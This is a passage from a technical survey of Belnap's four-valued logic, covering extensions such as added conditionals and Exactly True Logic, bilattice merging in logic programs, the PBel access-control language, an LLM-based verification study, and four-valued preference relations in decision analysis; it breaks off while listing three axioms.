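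Coniglio, Gomez–Pereira and Figallo (2022), in *On a four-valued logic of formal inconsistency and formal underterminedness*, cite a theorem that a logic in which both explosion and excluded middle fail needs at least four values. For explosion to fail, some designated value must have a designated negation, and for excluded middle to fail, some undesignated value must have an undesignated negation. For negation to be recognisable as denial, there must also be a designated value with an undesignated negation and an undesignated value with a designated one. No value can meet two of these four conditions, so three values are too few.

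The argument assumes a single set of designated values. If entailment is defined by the truth order instead, three linearly ordered values are enough for both principles to fail, but the resulting logic still validates the last row of the table. So the two definitions, which agree for Belnap's four values, differ when there are only three. Kapsner and Rivieccio (2023), in *The Value of the One Value*, remark that the three-valued order-based logic has received much less attention than Kleene's or Priest's.

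### The price when nobody disagrees

Belnap's logic lacks disjunctive syllogism even when the data are consistent, although giving it up is reasonable when they contain a contradiction. Suppose one clerk reports that the ambulance is at the north station or the south station (u ∨ v) and another reports that it is not at the north station (¬u). These reports are consistent, and anyone who heard them would send for the ambulance at the south station.

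Belnap's computer handles the first report by making two set-ups, one in which u is told true and one in which v is. The second report adds a "told false" mark to u in each:

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| First set-up | B | N |
| Second set-up | F | T |
| Answer | F | N |

The set-ups share no mark for v, so the computer answers "don't know" when the dispatcher asks whether the ambulance is at the south station. The first set-up causes this by treating the clerks as contradicting each other about the north station, which is possible but far-fetched.

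Arieli (1999), in *Multiple-Valued Logics for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, calls the logic "over-cautious" for this reason. Considering only the set-ups that contain as little information as possible does not make it less cautious, since Arieli proves that this changes none of the conclusions one can draw with "and", "or" and "not". Both set-ups in the table are already minimal in that sense.

The lack of a conditional is a related problem. Classical logicians can define "if p then q" as "not p or q". With that definition, inferring q from p and "if p then q" (modus ponens) is a form of disjunctive syllogism and fails in the same way. No other combination of "and", "or" and "not" would do much better, because any reasonable conditional should make "if p then p" a tautology, and Belnap's logic has no tautologies. *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a web page from the TPTP library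 of test problems for theorem-proving programs, notes the missing conditional and concludes "Not very useful!", which may be a joke about the title of Belnap's paper.

How serious this is depends on the task. In *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2024) use the logic only to describe events, to which they then assign probabilities, and point out that conditionals do not usually describe events. Belnap kept rules outside the language by treating them as instructions. A decision model that states its rules in the same language as its data needs more than the logic provides.

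### Adding connectives

The most direct remedy is to add a conditional with its own table. Arieli uses one, written ⊃, that depends only on whether its first part is designated:

| p ⊃ q | q = T | q = B | q = N | q = F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = T or B | T | B | N | F |
| p = N or F | T | T | T | T |

If p and p ⊃ q are both designated, the top row applies and q must be designated too, so modus ponens is valid. "If p then p" is now a tautology. Arieli shows that for sentences built only with "and", "or" and ⊃, the valid inferences are exactly the classical ones.

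However, the new conditional does not contrapose. If p is N and q is F, then p ⊃ q is T and ¬q is T, but ¬p is only N, so "not p" does not follow from "if p then q" and "not q". Arieli therefore defines a stronger conditional, p → q, as (p ⊃ q) ∧ (¬q ⊃ ¬p). It is designated exactly when q is at least as high as p in the truth order. This restores contraposition, but some other classical laws fail, such as p → (q → p).

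Scott's condition fails too. When p is N and q is F, p ⊃ q is T. If someone then affirms p, the conditional changes to F, so the computer has to withdraw an answer because it has received more information. Exchanging N and B also no longer preserves the logic, since N ⊃ F is T and B ⊃ F is F. Kapsner and Rivieccio point out that the two definitions of entailment agree only because the original language can express so little. Anyone who adds a conditional therefore has to choose between them.

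Other additions let the language talk about the reports themselves. Coniglio and colleagues describe a logic called BS4, which several researchers discovered independently, one of them while working on logic programming. Besides ⊃ it has a second negation, ~p, and a consistency operator, ∘p:

| p | ¬p | ~p | ∘p |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | F | T |
| B | B | F | F |
| N | N | T | F |
| F | T | T | T |

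One can read ~p as "nobody has affirmed p" and ∘p as "there are reports on p, and they agree". The second negation, ~, behaves classically, in that p and ~p together entail everything and "p or ~p" is a tautology. For ¬, explosion holds only for sentences marked as consistent, since no value makes p, ¬p and ∘p all designated.

This allows disjunctive syllogism wherever someone vouches for the data. If the dispatcher adds the premise ∘u, this rules out the set-up in which u is B, and it follows that the ambulance is at the south station. But someone has to supply that premise, and a later report may show that it was wrong.

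The connective ~ may be most useful for decisions because it lets a sentence distinguish missing from conflicting information. The sentence ~p ∧ ~¬p is T if p is N and F otherwise. No sentence built only from "and", "or" and "not" can do this, because swapping N and B leaves those connectives unchanged. In the 1990s Tsoukiàs and colleagues gave DDT, their logic for preferences, its own conditional.

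There is more than one way to add a classical negation. It has to turn designated values into undesignated ones and the reverse, but B can become either F or N, and N can become either T or B. BD2, the logic that Coniglio and colleagues develop, agrees with BS4 except that the negation of N is B. They report that Michael De and Hitoshi Omori compared several candidates and found that only the one exchanging B with N and T with F met all their conditions for a classical negation. Arieli and Avron survey this whole family of extensions in *Four-Valued Paradefinite Logics*.

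### Looking only at the least inconsistent set-ups

Another approach leaves the language unchanged and ignores set-ups with unnecessary conflicts. Priest proposed this for his own logic because he thought consistent premises should keep their classical consequences. Arieli generalises the idea to four values. Of the set-ups that make all the premises designated, his method discards any whose conflicting atomic sentences include all those of another such set-up and at least one more. A conclusion follows if it is designated in all the remaining set-ups.

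In the ambulance example, the first set-up has a conflict about u and the second has none, so only the second remains and v follows. The method also works when the database contains an unrelated contradiction, such as the two reports about the bridge. Every set-up has a conflict about the bridge, but the best ones have no other conflict, so the dispatcher can still conclude that the ambulance is at the south station. The generator's state still does not follow from the database.

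In one of Arieli's examples, a knowledge base contains the statements that birds fly, that penguins are birds and do not fly, and that Tweety is a bird. In Belnap's logic, the only definite conclusion about Tweety is that it is a bird, which is already in the knowledge base. If only the least inconsistent set-ups are considered, it also follows that Tweety flies. Once the fact that Tweety is a penguin is added, it follows that Tweety does not fly, and the earlier conclusion no longer follows.

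Adding premises can thus remove conclusions, which logicians call nonmonotonic reasoning. People often reason this way, but Belnap's computer was supposed never to take back an answer of "told true". Checking any step of an inference also requires looking at the rest of the data, because a new report about u may undo the step that led to v.

Arieli studies two versions. The first counts only B as a defect. When the premises are consistent, it yields the classical conclusions, except for tautologies such as "q or not q" and conclusions whose normal form includes one. The second counts both B and N as defects and yields exactly the classical conclusions whenever the premises are consistent.

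The second version has the drawback that its best set-ups never use N when the premises contain only "and", "or" and "not". Changing a sentence from N to T only adds a mark, so every premise that was told true stays told true, and the set-up has one defect fewer. Arieli observes that the logic is therefore three-valued in this case. It recovers all of classical reasoning by treating every gap as filled. A dispatcher who needs to know what nobody has reported should use the first version or keep a separate record of the original marks.

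### Accepting only T

In *Nothing but the truth* (2013), Andreas Pietz and Umberto Rivieccio dispute the choice of designated values. They keep the truth tables but find it more plausible at first sight to designate only T, and they call the result Exactly True Logic.

Pietz (now Kapsner) and Rivieccio returned to the question ten years later with the example of a crude satellite navigation device that displays text messages. At a junction, it displays messages that straight ahead is wrong, that left is wrong, and that left is correct. It displays nothing about turning right. Straight ahead therefore has the value F, left has B, and right has N, and none of these values is a good basis for choosing a direction. Kapsner and Rivieccio argue that if logic is supposed to preserve whatever makes information fit to act on, it should preserve T.

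Disjunctive syllogism is valid in this logic. In the ambulance example, the first set-up is no longer a counterexample, because ¬u has the value B there instead of T. Explosion is also valid, since "p and not p" is never T. In an interview with the logician Heinrich Wansing, Belnap said he had no feeling about the proposal, but he agreed the loss of paraconsistency was a drawback. Kapsner and Rivieccio reply that one should choose designated values according to what the values mean. If B means that sources disagree, and people should not rely on disputed information, then wanting paraconsistency is not a reason to designate B.

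They are surely right about the driver, but the three-valued logic has to come in later than Belnap's. If the dispatcher gives it the two conflicting reports about the bridge as premises, it follows that the generator works, just as in classical logic. To avoid this, the computer must first record the reports and calculate the values, then pass on only the sentences with the value T.

Even this filter accepts some odd sentences. "The bridge is open or the generator works" still has the value T, and so does (p ∧ ¬p) ∨ (q ∧ ¬q), a disjunction of two contradictions. Each contradiction entails everything on its own, but their disjunction does not, so reasoning by cases, which is valid in Belnap's logic, is invalid here.

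Kapsner and Rivieccio admit that such sentences are a problem but note that Belnap's logic designates them too. Kapsner has suggested adding two values, "contestedly true" and "contestedly false", so that an "or" sentence like the one about the bridge and the generator no longer counts as exactly true. If T is then the only designated value, the resulting logic is Kleene's.

Pietz and Rivieccio also expected a neat system of step-by-step proof rules for their logic to be hard to find. Wintein and Muskens (2015) supplied one in *A Gentzen Calculus for Nothing but the Truth*. Pietz and Rivieccio's logic lies between Belnap's and Kleene's in strength. Later research has found at least as many other logics between Belnap's and classical logic as there are real numbers, so someone who wants to strengthen Belnap's logic a little has no obvious one to choose.

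### Four values against three

All of these remedies keep the four values. In *The Value of the 4 Values*, Arieli and Avron (1998) argued that three values are not enough and that more than four are not needed.

Arieli and Avron showed that four values are enough to characterise the most useful logics based on bilattices. They compare the role of the four values among bilattices to that of true and false among Boolean algebras, the structures that correspond to classical logic. Arieli's thesis, which Avron supervised, gives a proof. Every value in a bilattice of any size falls into one of four classes, according to whether it is designated and whether its negation is. If each value is replaced by T, F, B or N accordingly, the operations give matching results. Any countermodel in the larger structure therefore becomes a four-valued countermodel, and the converse also holds.

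Arieli shows that four-valued logic can reproduce the reasoning of both standard three-valued logics, Priest's and Kleene's. Adding the premise p ∨ ¬p for each atomic sentence p rules out N and gives Priest's logic. Adding (p ∧ ¬p) ⊃ f for each p, where f is a sentence that always has the value F, rules out B and gives Kleene's. Ruling out B requires the added conditional ⊃. Premises built only with "and", "or" and "not" cannot exclude B, because a set-up that makes every atomic sentence B satisfies all of them. Arieli and Avron conclude that four values are better than three, at least for handling inconsistent or uncertain information.

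That conclusion holds for someone who needs to represent both missing and conflicting information. A database in which every entry has at least one report could use Priest's three values without losing anything, and Arieli's second remedy also ends up with those three values.

The comparison with Boolean algebras also has limits. Any equation that holds for true and false holds in every Boolean algebra, but Arieli gives a distributive law that holds for Belnap's four values and fails in some larger bilattices. Sorting values into four classes preserves which conclusions follow from which premises, but it may lose other information. Two values in the same class lead to the same conclusions even if one represents much stronger evidence, so a model that ranks alternatives by strength of evidence cannot simply replace its values with these four.

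## Merging sources: bilattices, logic programs and access decisions, from 1986

Belnap's computer merges reports about simple facts by adding marks. If the sources are computers that work out their own answers, we also have to decide how to combine those answers. Fitting (1989), in *Bilattices and the Semantics of Logic Programming*, starts with the question of whether Willie wore a hat when he left this morning. Suppose one person says yes and another says no. We could settle on yes because somebody said yes, or on no because somebody said no. We could also decide that the disagreement gives us no information, or too much. Belnap's "or" gives yes and his "and" gives no. The other two responses need operators based on the information order, which Fitting took from work by Matthew Ginsberg.

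### From four values to bilattices

Ginsberg (1986), in *Multi-valued Logics*, wanted one framework for several kinds of reasoning that researchers in artificial intelligence had developed separately. He combined Scott's proposal to order truth values by how true they are with Sandewall's proposal to order them by how complete the information behind them is. Sandewall's values were sets of possible probabilities. If we know a coin is fair, the set for heads contains only 0.5, but if we know nothing about the coin, it contains every probability from 0 to 1.

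A bilattice is a set of values with both orders, in which every collection of values has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound in each order. The usual definition also requires a negation that affects the two orders as Belnap's does and gives back the original value when applied twice. Belnap's four values form the smallest bilattice in which neither order is trivial.

Ginsberg's main example of a larger bilattice has seven values and handles rules with exceptions. It adds "true by default", "false by default" and "both by default" to Belnap's four. Because Tweety is a bird, "Tweety flies" is at first true by default. If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, the sentence becomes F. This counts as a gain in information because all the default values lie below T and F in the information order. With only Belnap's four values, the sentence would have gone from T to B, as if two sources had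 contradicted each other.

Ginsberg also used lists of reasons as values. If p stands for "q, or both r and s", and the database contains q, r and s, the value of p lists q as one reason for p and r and s together as a separate reason. Belnap's marks show only that p has some support.

Fitting describes a general method, also due to Ginsberg, for building bilattices. Each value is a pair, with one entry from a scale of support for a statement and one from a scale of opposition to it. A value is higher in the truth order if it has more support and less opposition, and higher in the information order if it has more of both. If each scale contains only 0 and 1, the result is Belnap's four pairs. The scales may differ; for example, two levels of support and three of opposition give six values, although negation can then no longer just swap the entries. Using all the numbers from 0 to 1 gives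 degrees of support and opposition.

### Consensus and gullibility

The two merging operators are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound in the information order. Fitting (1991), in *Kleene's Logic, Generalized*, calls the first one consensus, because it yields the most that two sources agree on. He calls the other gullibility, because it accepts whatever it is told. In pair notation they are:

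- Consensus: (a,b) ⊗ (c,d) = (min(a,c), min(b,d))
- Gullibility: (a,b) ⊕ (c,d) = (max(a,c), max(b,d))

Consensus keeps a mark only if both sources have it, and gullibility keeps a mark if at least one source has it.

| Values to merge | Consensus ⊗ | Gullibility ⊕ |
|---|---|---|
| T and F | (min(1,0), min(0,1)) = (0,0) = N | (max(1,0), max(0,1)) = (1,1) = B |
| T and N | (min(1,0), min(0,0)) = (0,0) = N | (max(1,0), max(0,0)) = (1,0) = T |
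| B and F | (min(1,0), min(1,1)) = (0,1) = F | (max(1,0), max(1,1)) = (1,1) = B |

The consensus of T and F is N, which is also the consensus of two sources that have no information. A dispatcher who merged the reports about the bridge this way could not tell whether to send a car or to call the police and the engineers. Consensus also discards a report whenever the other source has none, as the second row shows, so almost nothing remains if the sources cover different things.

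Gullibility avoids both problems, and Belnap's computer uses it to collect reports. The computer uses consensus only to combine its set-ups after an either-or message. Those set-ups are alternative accounts of the same reports, so the computer should accept only what holds in all of them.

Fitting calls the exchange of N and B conflation. It turns each merging operator into the other and leaves "and", "or" and "not" unchanged. Ruet (1996) proves in *Complete Sets of Connectives and Complete Sequent Calculus for Belnap's Logic* that "not", "and", consensus, conflation and constants for the four values can together express every function on them.

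### Why each operator should respect the other order

Fitting calls a bilattice interlaced if the operators of each order are monotonic in the other order. This means that if the parts of an "and" or "or" sentence gain information, the whole sentence must not lose any, which is Scott's condition again. It also means that if a source changes its answer to one more favourable to the statement, the merged answer must not become less favourable.

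Ginsberg's seven values for default reasoning violate the second requirement, obvious as it may look. Suppose one adviser rates a proposal F and another rates it "both by default". The consensus is "both by default", since F contains all of that information and more. If the first adviser softens F to "false by default", the consensus drops to "false by default", which is lower in the truth order than "both by default", so the proposal does worse even though the objection to it has become weaker.

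Ginsberg's 1986 definition requires each operation to respect the other order, so his own example seems to violate it. Fitting made the condition explicit and proved that every bilattice built from pairs satisfies it, including Belnap's. The first requirement ensures that a program's rules have a stable outcome, and the second prevents perverse results like the one above when someone merges opinions.

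### Three rules, one conflict and one gap

A logic program consists of rules of the form "head ← body". The head is an atomic sentence, and it receives whatever value the body has. Fitting considers programs whose rules are spread over several sites that can query one another. Suppose the city's systems contain these three:

1. open ← police ⊕ engineers
2. generator ← generator
3. transfer ← open ∧ generator

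In the first rule, "police" and "engineers" stand for the two reports on whether the bridge is open, with the given values T and F. The second rule makes the generator's status depend only on itself. Such a circle can arise if the hospital's system copies the status from the city's system, the city's system copies it from the hospital's, and we leave out the intermediate step. Under the third rule, an ambulance can transfer a patient to the hospital if the bridge is open and the generator works.

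The evaluation starts by assigning N to all three heads. In each round, it calculates the value of every body from the previous round's values and copies the results to the heads.

| Round | open | generator | transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N | N | N |
| 1 | B | N | N |
| 2 | B | N | F |
| 3 | B | N | F |

In round 1, "open" becomes T ⊕ F = B. "Transfer" stays N in that round because both parts of its body were N in round 0, and in round 2 "transfer" becomes B ∧ N = F. Round 3 changes nothing, so the evaluation has reached a fixed point, an assignment that the rules reproduce.

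Interlacing guarantees that the process reaches a least fixed point. All the operators in the rules respect the information order, so each round can only add marks. With three heads there are at most six marks to add, so the process must stop. With infinitely many atomic sentences it may take infinitely many rounds, but a least fixed point still exists.

The answer about the transfer depends on the operator in the first rule. If the rule used consensus or "or" instead of gullibility, "open" would be N, and "transfer" would also be N because T ∧ N is N. The dispatcher gets a plain no only because gullibility preserves the engineers' denial.

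The rule about the generator is compatible with all four values, so the program has several fixed points. Classical logic programming would use the one lowest in the truth order, which makes the generator F. Fitting chooses the one lowest in the information order, which contains only what the rules force. He also proves that, for programs without negation and with finitely many truth values that satisfy the distributive laws, this fixed point is the consensus of the lowest and highest fixed points in the truth order. Here the lowest makes both the generator and the transfer F, and the highest makes the generator T and the transfer B. Their consensus is N for the generator and F for the transfer, as in the table.

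Fitting's method can produce B, the value for conflict, only where a programmer has written the merging operator ⊕. If two rules have the same head, logic programming normally joins their bodies with "or", so a yes from one rule overrides a no from the other.

Fitting's treatment of gaps is less suitable for decisions. He assigns F to any atomic sentence that is not the head of a rule. He considered N, but F was technically convenient and agreed with negation as failure, the convention by which logic programs treat whatever they cannot prove as false. A site with no rules about the bridge therefore answers "no". Merging this with another site's "yes" gives T ⊕ F = B, a conflict, even though the first site has no information about the bridge. If the first site had answered N, the result would have been T.

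Answer set programming, a widely used descendant of logic programming, avoids this confusion by having two negations. Default negation means that there is no information that p is true, and classical negation means that there is explicit information that p is false. Han (2020), in *Implementing Belnap-Logical Conflation and Implication Operators in Answer Set Programming*, points out that the original version with both negations needed a special clause to make a contradiction entail every conclusion. Without that clause, a program can derive both p and its classical negation without affecting unrelated conclusions, or it can derive neither. Belnap's values then describe the results naturally. Han also shows that default negation is closely related to conflation, which had seemed to have no intuitive meaning. No single conditional is right for every rule, so Han defines a general one that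 covers several candidates and runs in existing answer set systems.

### Granting and refusing access

Access control is a small decision model with two possible actions, granting or refusing a request, for example to read a file or to send a data packet into a network. Several departments may have written the rules without consulting each other, so the rules together can grant a request, deny it, do both or do neither. Bruns, Dantas and Huth (2007), in *A Simple and Expressive Semantic Framework for Policy Composition in Access Control*, identified these four conditions (grant, deny, conflict and unspecified) with Belnap's four values. Bruns and Huth, in *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, develop this into a policy language called PBel, pronounced "Pebble". The values now describe what the rules prescribe, so T means that some rule grants the request and none denies it.

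The basic rules of PBel give T or F to the requests that meet a condition and N to all others. Consider a hospital with two policies, adapted from an example by Bruns and Huth. The medical board allows physicians, including surgeons, to prescribe any medicine. The pharmacy forbids surgeons and students to prescribe cough medicine. Four people now ask to prescribe cough medicine:

| Who asks | Medical board | Pharmacy | Merged with ⊕ | After "denial wins" | After default refusal |
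|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General physician | T | N | T | T | T |
| Surgeon | T | F | B | F | F |
| Student | N | F | F | F | F |
| Physiotherapist | N | N | N | N | F |

The "denial wins" rule replaces B with F, and the default replaces N with F. Together they turn every request into a definite grant or refusal, which the system needs because the surgeon cannot wait for the board and the pharmacy to meet.

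The order of these steps matters. Suppose each department fills its own gaps with refusals before the hospital merges the policies. The pharmacy has no rule about general physicians, so its answer for them changes from N to F. Merging then gives T ⊕ F = B, which "denial wins" turns into a refusal. As a result, nobody in the hospital can prescribe cough medicine, although neither department wanted that.

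Bruns and Huth give the example of two city libraries. One lets the public use its coatroom, and the other has no coatroom and so no rule about one. If the second library refuses whatever its rules do not cover, the combined policy bars the public from the first library's coatroom. They conclude that it may be better to resolve conflicts only at the top level, after merging. Fitting's uninformed site has the same problem because it also turns a gap into a denial before anyone merges the answers.

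A hospital could also resolve conflicts by following the rule for the more specific role in a hierarchy. The surgeon would still be refused cough medicine, because the pharmacy's rule is about surgeons and the board's is about physicians in general. But if one rule denied a drug to physicians and another allowed it to surgeons, the specific rule would grant the surgeon's request, while "denial wins" would refuse it. The hospital could also send requests that no rule covers to its emergency policy instead of refusing them, using PBel's priority operator, which applies a second policy whenever the first returns N.

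The last column of the hospital table contains three refusals, each with a different cause. The student's refusal needs no further attention. The surgeon was refused because two departments disagree, and the physiotherapist because nobody has written a rule. The hospital can tell these cases apart only if it keeps the merged values as well as the final decisions. Bruns and Huth argue that a two-valued language loses this information because combining two policies in it resolves every conflict immediately. In PBel, policy writers can resolve the conflicts they expect and leave unexpected ones visible.

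They can also look for problems before anyone makes a request. For each policy, Bruns and Huth calculate one two-valued formula for the requests that some rule grants and another for those that some rule denies. The policy can produce a conflict if some request satisfies both formulas, and a gap if some request satisfies neither. A standard solver for propositional logic can search for such requests. In the worst case the search is as hard as checking whether a formula is a tautology, a problem with no known method that is always fast.

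Bruns and Huth applied the method to a university's firewall policy with six rules, in which earlier rules take priority. One rule admits incoming packets from trusted machines, and the last blocks all other incoming packets. Without the priorities these two rules would conflict, but the conflict is harmless because the exception for trusted machines is evidently intentional. They also found that no rule covers invalid outgoing packets. Assuming that all outgoing packets are valid closes this gap in the analysis, but somebody has to check that the assumption is true of the network.

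Belnap's values don't match existing systems exactly. XACML, a standard language for access policies, also has four results: permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate. "Indeterminate" can mean that an error occurred during processing, and Bruns and Huth think it should sometimes count as B and sometimes as N. Tsankov and colleagues (2014) brought access policies and logic programs together in BelLog, which extends the database language Datalog with Belnap's values. They wanted one language that could express both the delegation of authority and the combination of policies, because earlier formal languages could handle only one of the two.

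### A language model as one of the sources

The system mentioned earlier, in which a large language model separately tries to verify and refute each statement, also merges sources. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Bradley Allen and colleagues repeat each request several times and take the majority answer. The program then stores the resulting pair of answers, so each statement keeps the same value throughout a derivation.

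They tested this on two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers, half of them correct. One set came from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and the other from SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. Six models judged the answers, using three styles of prompt. The researchers counted T and F as verdicts and B and N as abstentions, then compared the results with those from asking the same models only whether each answer was true or false. They measured accuracy by macro F1, which averages performance on the correct and incorrect answers and has a maximum of 1.

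| Larger models | Score with two questions | Share of items with a verdict | Score with one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.699 | 59% | 0.633 |
| SimpleQA | 0.736 | 58% | 0.657 |

Averaged over all the models, including the smaller ones, asking two questions raised the score by 0.062 but left nearly half of the items without a verdict. It also took about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The comparison somewhat favours the two-question method, because the one-question judges had to answer the hard items that the two-question judges could skip. A fairer test would let both skip the same number of items. The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would score.

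In a second demonstration, Allen and colleagues built a database about medicines with 28 general rules and 200 facts about individual drugs. They deliberately made some of the rules false, such as one stating that opioids are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements, submitted them to GPT-4o for evaluation, and found 92 conflicts, including one for each of the 25 opioids in the database. In each conflict, the rules imply a statement and GPT-4o refutes it, so the combined value is T ⊕ F = B. Because its logic is paraconsistent, the program could list all 92 conflicts and keep using the rest of the database.

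The paper proves that the reasoning is sound and complete, but this does not guarantee that the model's judgments are correct. The values also do not reliably separate conflicts from gaps. With one style of prompt on SimpleQA, the GPT models returned B for 59% of the items and N for about 0.1%, while the Claude models returned B for about 20% and N for about 30%. The questions were the same, so much of the difference must come from how the models tend to answer.

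One of the two gaps in the medicine database concerned the statement that aspirin is safe for the heart, which the model could neither verify nor refute. Allen and colleagues explain that low doses protect the heart in some groups of patients but carry a risk of bleeding in others. Because this is evidence on both sides, a person who had read it would more naturally answer B rather than N. Someone who relied on the N would look for studies that already exist.

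## Ten preference relations from four values, 1992 to 1997

A decision analyst often starts by recording how a person or committee compares each pair of alternatives, before anyone chooses. Alexis Tsoukiàs, a decision analyst at Université Paris Dauphine, was using Belnap's values for such records by 1992, when he wrote a research report with the computer scientists Patrick Doherty and Dimiter Driankov of Linköping University in Sweden. Their logic, DDT, evidently takes its name from their initials. Tsoukiàs and Philippe Vincke of the Université Libre de Bruxelles then built a theory of preference on it.

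### What a single number leaves out

According to Öztürk and colleagues, the possible replies to an analyst who asks whether x is preferred to y include "yes", "no", "I do not know", "yes and no" and "it might be". Classical relations cannot represent the last three. In *A new axiomatic foundation of the partial comparability theory* (1995), Tsoukiàs and Vincke wanted a language that gives every statement a definite value, distinguishes missing from conflicting information, and can serve as a basis for practical methods.

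Most researchers who found classical relations too rigid had turned to fuzzy ones, in which a statement such as S(x,y) has a credibility between 0 and 1. Suppose an analyst gives "repairing the bridge is at least as good as replacing it" a credibility of 0.2. The credibility may be low because the engineers have strong evidence against the statement, or because nobody has looked into it. In both cases, the usual fuzzy negation gives "repair is not at least as good" a credibility of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so ignorance looks like a fairly strong case against repair. Tsoukiàs and Vincke, in *Extended Preference Structures in MultiCriteria Decision Aid* (1997), gave this as their reason for not using fuzzy relations.

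The objection applies to fuzzy models that use one number per statement, but not to models that use separate numbers for the evidence for and against it. Tsoukiàs helped to develop a model of the second kind from 1998. He and Vincke had also tried modal logics, which have operators for "knows" and "believes", but gave them up because it was not obvious how to extend them to relations between objects.

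### Two new negations and a conditional

A first-order logic can express relations between objects and has words for "all" and "some". DDT extends Belnap's logic to first order by assigning two lists of ordered pairs to each relation S, such as "at least as good as". One list holds the pairs with evidence for S, and the other holds the pairs with evidence against it. In classical logic, the second list contains every pair missing from the first. In DDT, a pair can also be on both lists or on neither, which gives the four values.

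Belnap's negation exchanges the two lists. DDT has two further operations, the weak negation ≁p and the complement −p:

| p | Negation ¬p | Weak negation ≁p | Complement −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | B | F |
| B | B | T | N |
| N | N | F | B |
| F | T | N | T |

In pair notation, ≁(a,b) = (a, 1−b) and −(a,b) = (1−a, 1−b). The weak negation keeps the "told true" mark and reverses the other, while the complement reverses both. Applying the weak negation and then the ordinary one, and repeating both steps, gives the complement: (a,b) becomes (a, 1−b), then (1−b, a), then (1−b, 1−a) and finally (1−a, 1−b).

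Tsoukiàs reads ≁p as "perhaps not p". This reading does not help much, because ≁p has the value N when sources have only denied p. The weak negation is better understood by what it adds to the language. Belnap's connectives and the complement treat N and B symmetrically, but the weak negation turns B into T and N into F. With it, the language can express every function on the four values, as Dubarle had already shown in his manuscript of 1963.

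The complement is the operation that De and Omori later singled out as the one fully classical negation for Belnap's values. "p or −p" is always T, for instance. DDT therefore defines its conditional, p → q, as −p ∨ q, "the complement of p, or q":

| p → q | q = T | q = B | q = N | q = F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = T | T | B | N | F |
| p = B | T | T | N | N |
| p = N | T | B | T | B |
| p = F | T | T | T | T |

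The conditional p → q is T exactly when the value of q is at least as high as that of p in the truth order. Modus ponens works because if p and p → q both have designated values, so does q. Like Arieli's conditional, both new operations violate Scott's condition, so a computer can have to take back an answer when new reports arrive. The complement also produces values that no longer describe reports. If nobody has said anything about p, −p has the value B, although no sources disagree.

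Explosion, written as a conditional, is (p ∧ ¬p) → q. If p is B and q is F, then p ∧ ¬p is B, and B → F is −B ∨ F = N ∨ F = N. The formula is therefore not a law of DDT, so when two advisers argue for and against the same plan, their contradiction does not imply every other claim.

Explosion returns when the complement replaces the negation. Whatever value p has, p ∧ −p is F, and a conditional with an F antecedent is always T, so (p ∧ −p) → q is a law. Explosion also returns for statements about the values themselves, such as "p is exactly T", which can only be T or F. Tsoukiàs calls DDT "weakly paraconsistent" for this reason. DDT can therefore handle advisers who disagree about a bridge, but not a database that records both that somebody has made a case for repair and that nobody has.

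Tsoukiàs also defines a "strong consequence", which requires the conclusion to be exactly T whenever all the premises are. Explosion is valid under this definition, as it is in Pietz and Rivieccio's later logic. Conflicting evidence therefore avoids explosion only if it is treated as a value of S(x,y), rather than entered as two exactly true premises, S(x,y) and its negation.

### From two statements to ten relations

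Tsoukiàs and Vincke require more evidence for a mark than Belnap does. Belnap's computer marks a sentence "told true" after one report. In the preference model, S(x,y) is marked "told true" only if there are sufficient positive reasons for it, and "told false" only if there are sufficient negative reasons against it. Someone has to decide how much is sufficient, and N now applies when the evidence is weak as well as when there is none.

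Each of S(x,y) and S(y,x) has one of four values, which makes sixteen combinations. In four of them the two values are the same. The other twelve form six mirror-image pairs; (F,T), for example, is (T,F) with x and y exchanged. Counting each mirror-image pair as one relation leaves ten. The last column below lists the classical relations that could result once somebody has settled every N and B as T or F:

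| S(x,y), S(y,x) | What the analyst can report | What it may turn out to be |
|---|---|---|
| (T,F) | x is strictly better | strict preference for x |
| (T,T) | x and y are equivalent | indifference |
| (F,F) | there is a clear case against both statements | incomparability |
| (T,N) | x is at least as good; too little is known about the reverse | strict preference for x, or indifference |
| (T,B) | x is at least as good; the evidence about the reverse conflicts | strict preference for x, or indifference |
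| (N,F) | y is not at least as good; too little is known about whether x is | strict preference for x, or incomparability |
| (B,F) | y is not at least as good; the evidence about whether x is conflicts | strict preference for x, or incomparability |
| (N,N) | too little is known in either direction | any of the classical relations |
| (B,B) | the evidence conflicts in both directions | any of the classical relations |
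| (B,N) | the evidence for x conflicts, and too little is known about y | any of the classical relations |

The entry for the bridge is now (N,N) if the city has no estimates and (F,F) if its estimates point strongly in opposite directions. Classical logic did not distinguish these two situations.

Tsoukiàs and Vincke describe (N,N) and (B,B) as hesitation between equivalence and opposition. That seems too narrow, because the estimates for the bridge, once they arrive, may well show that repair is strictly better.

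The papers name the ten relations by letters, but the pairs of values are less ambiguous because the lettering changes between papers. V stands for (F,N) in 1995 and for (N,F) in the 1997 table, and in 1998 the letter Q was replaced by T, which also marks truth.

The new negations give a formula for each relation. Four expressions are each exactly T for only one value of S(x,y): S(x,y) itself for T, its weak negation for B, its complement for F, and the complement of its weak negation for N. Joining one of these expressions with one for S(y,x) by "and" therefore gives a formula that is exactly T for only one pair of values. For example, S(x,y) ∧ −S(y,x) is exactly T for (T,F), and S(x,y) ∧ ≁S(y,x) is exactly T for (T,B). For any two alternatives, exactly one of the sixteen formulas is T.

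Values other than T are of little use in these formulas. When S(x,y) is T and there is no information about S(y,x), the formula for strict preference has the value T ∧ B = B, as if the information conflicted. Tsoukiàs and Vincke therefore classify each pair only by the formula whose value is exactly T.

### The bound and the three axioms

Why stop at ten? Tsoukiàs and Vincke argue that a set of preference relations should satisfy three axioms:

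1. Any two alternatives stand in exactly one of the relations.
2. Which relation holds between x and y depends only on information about x and y.
3. Each relation has a combination of properties, such as symmetry, that no other relation in the set has.

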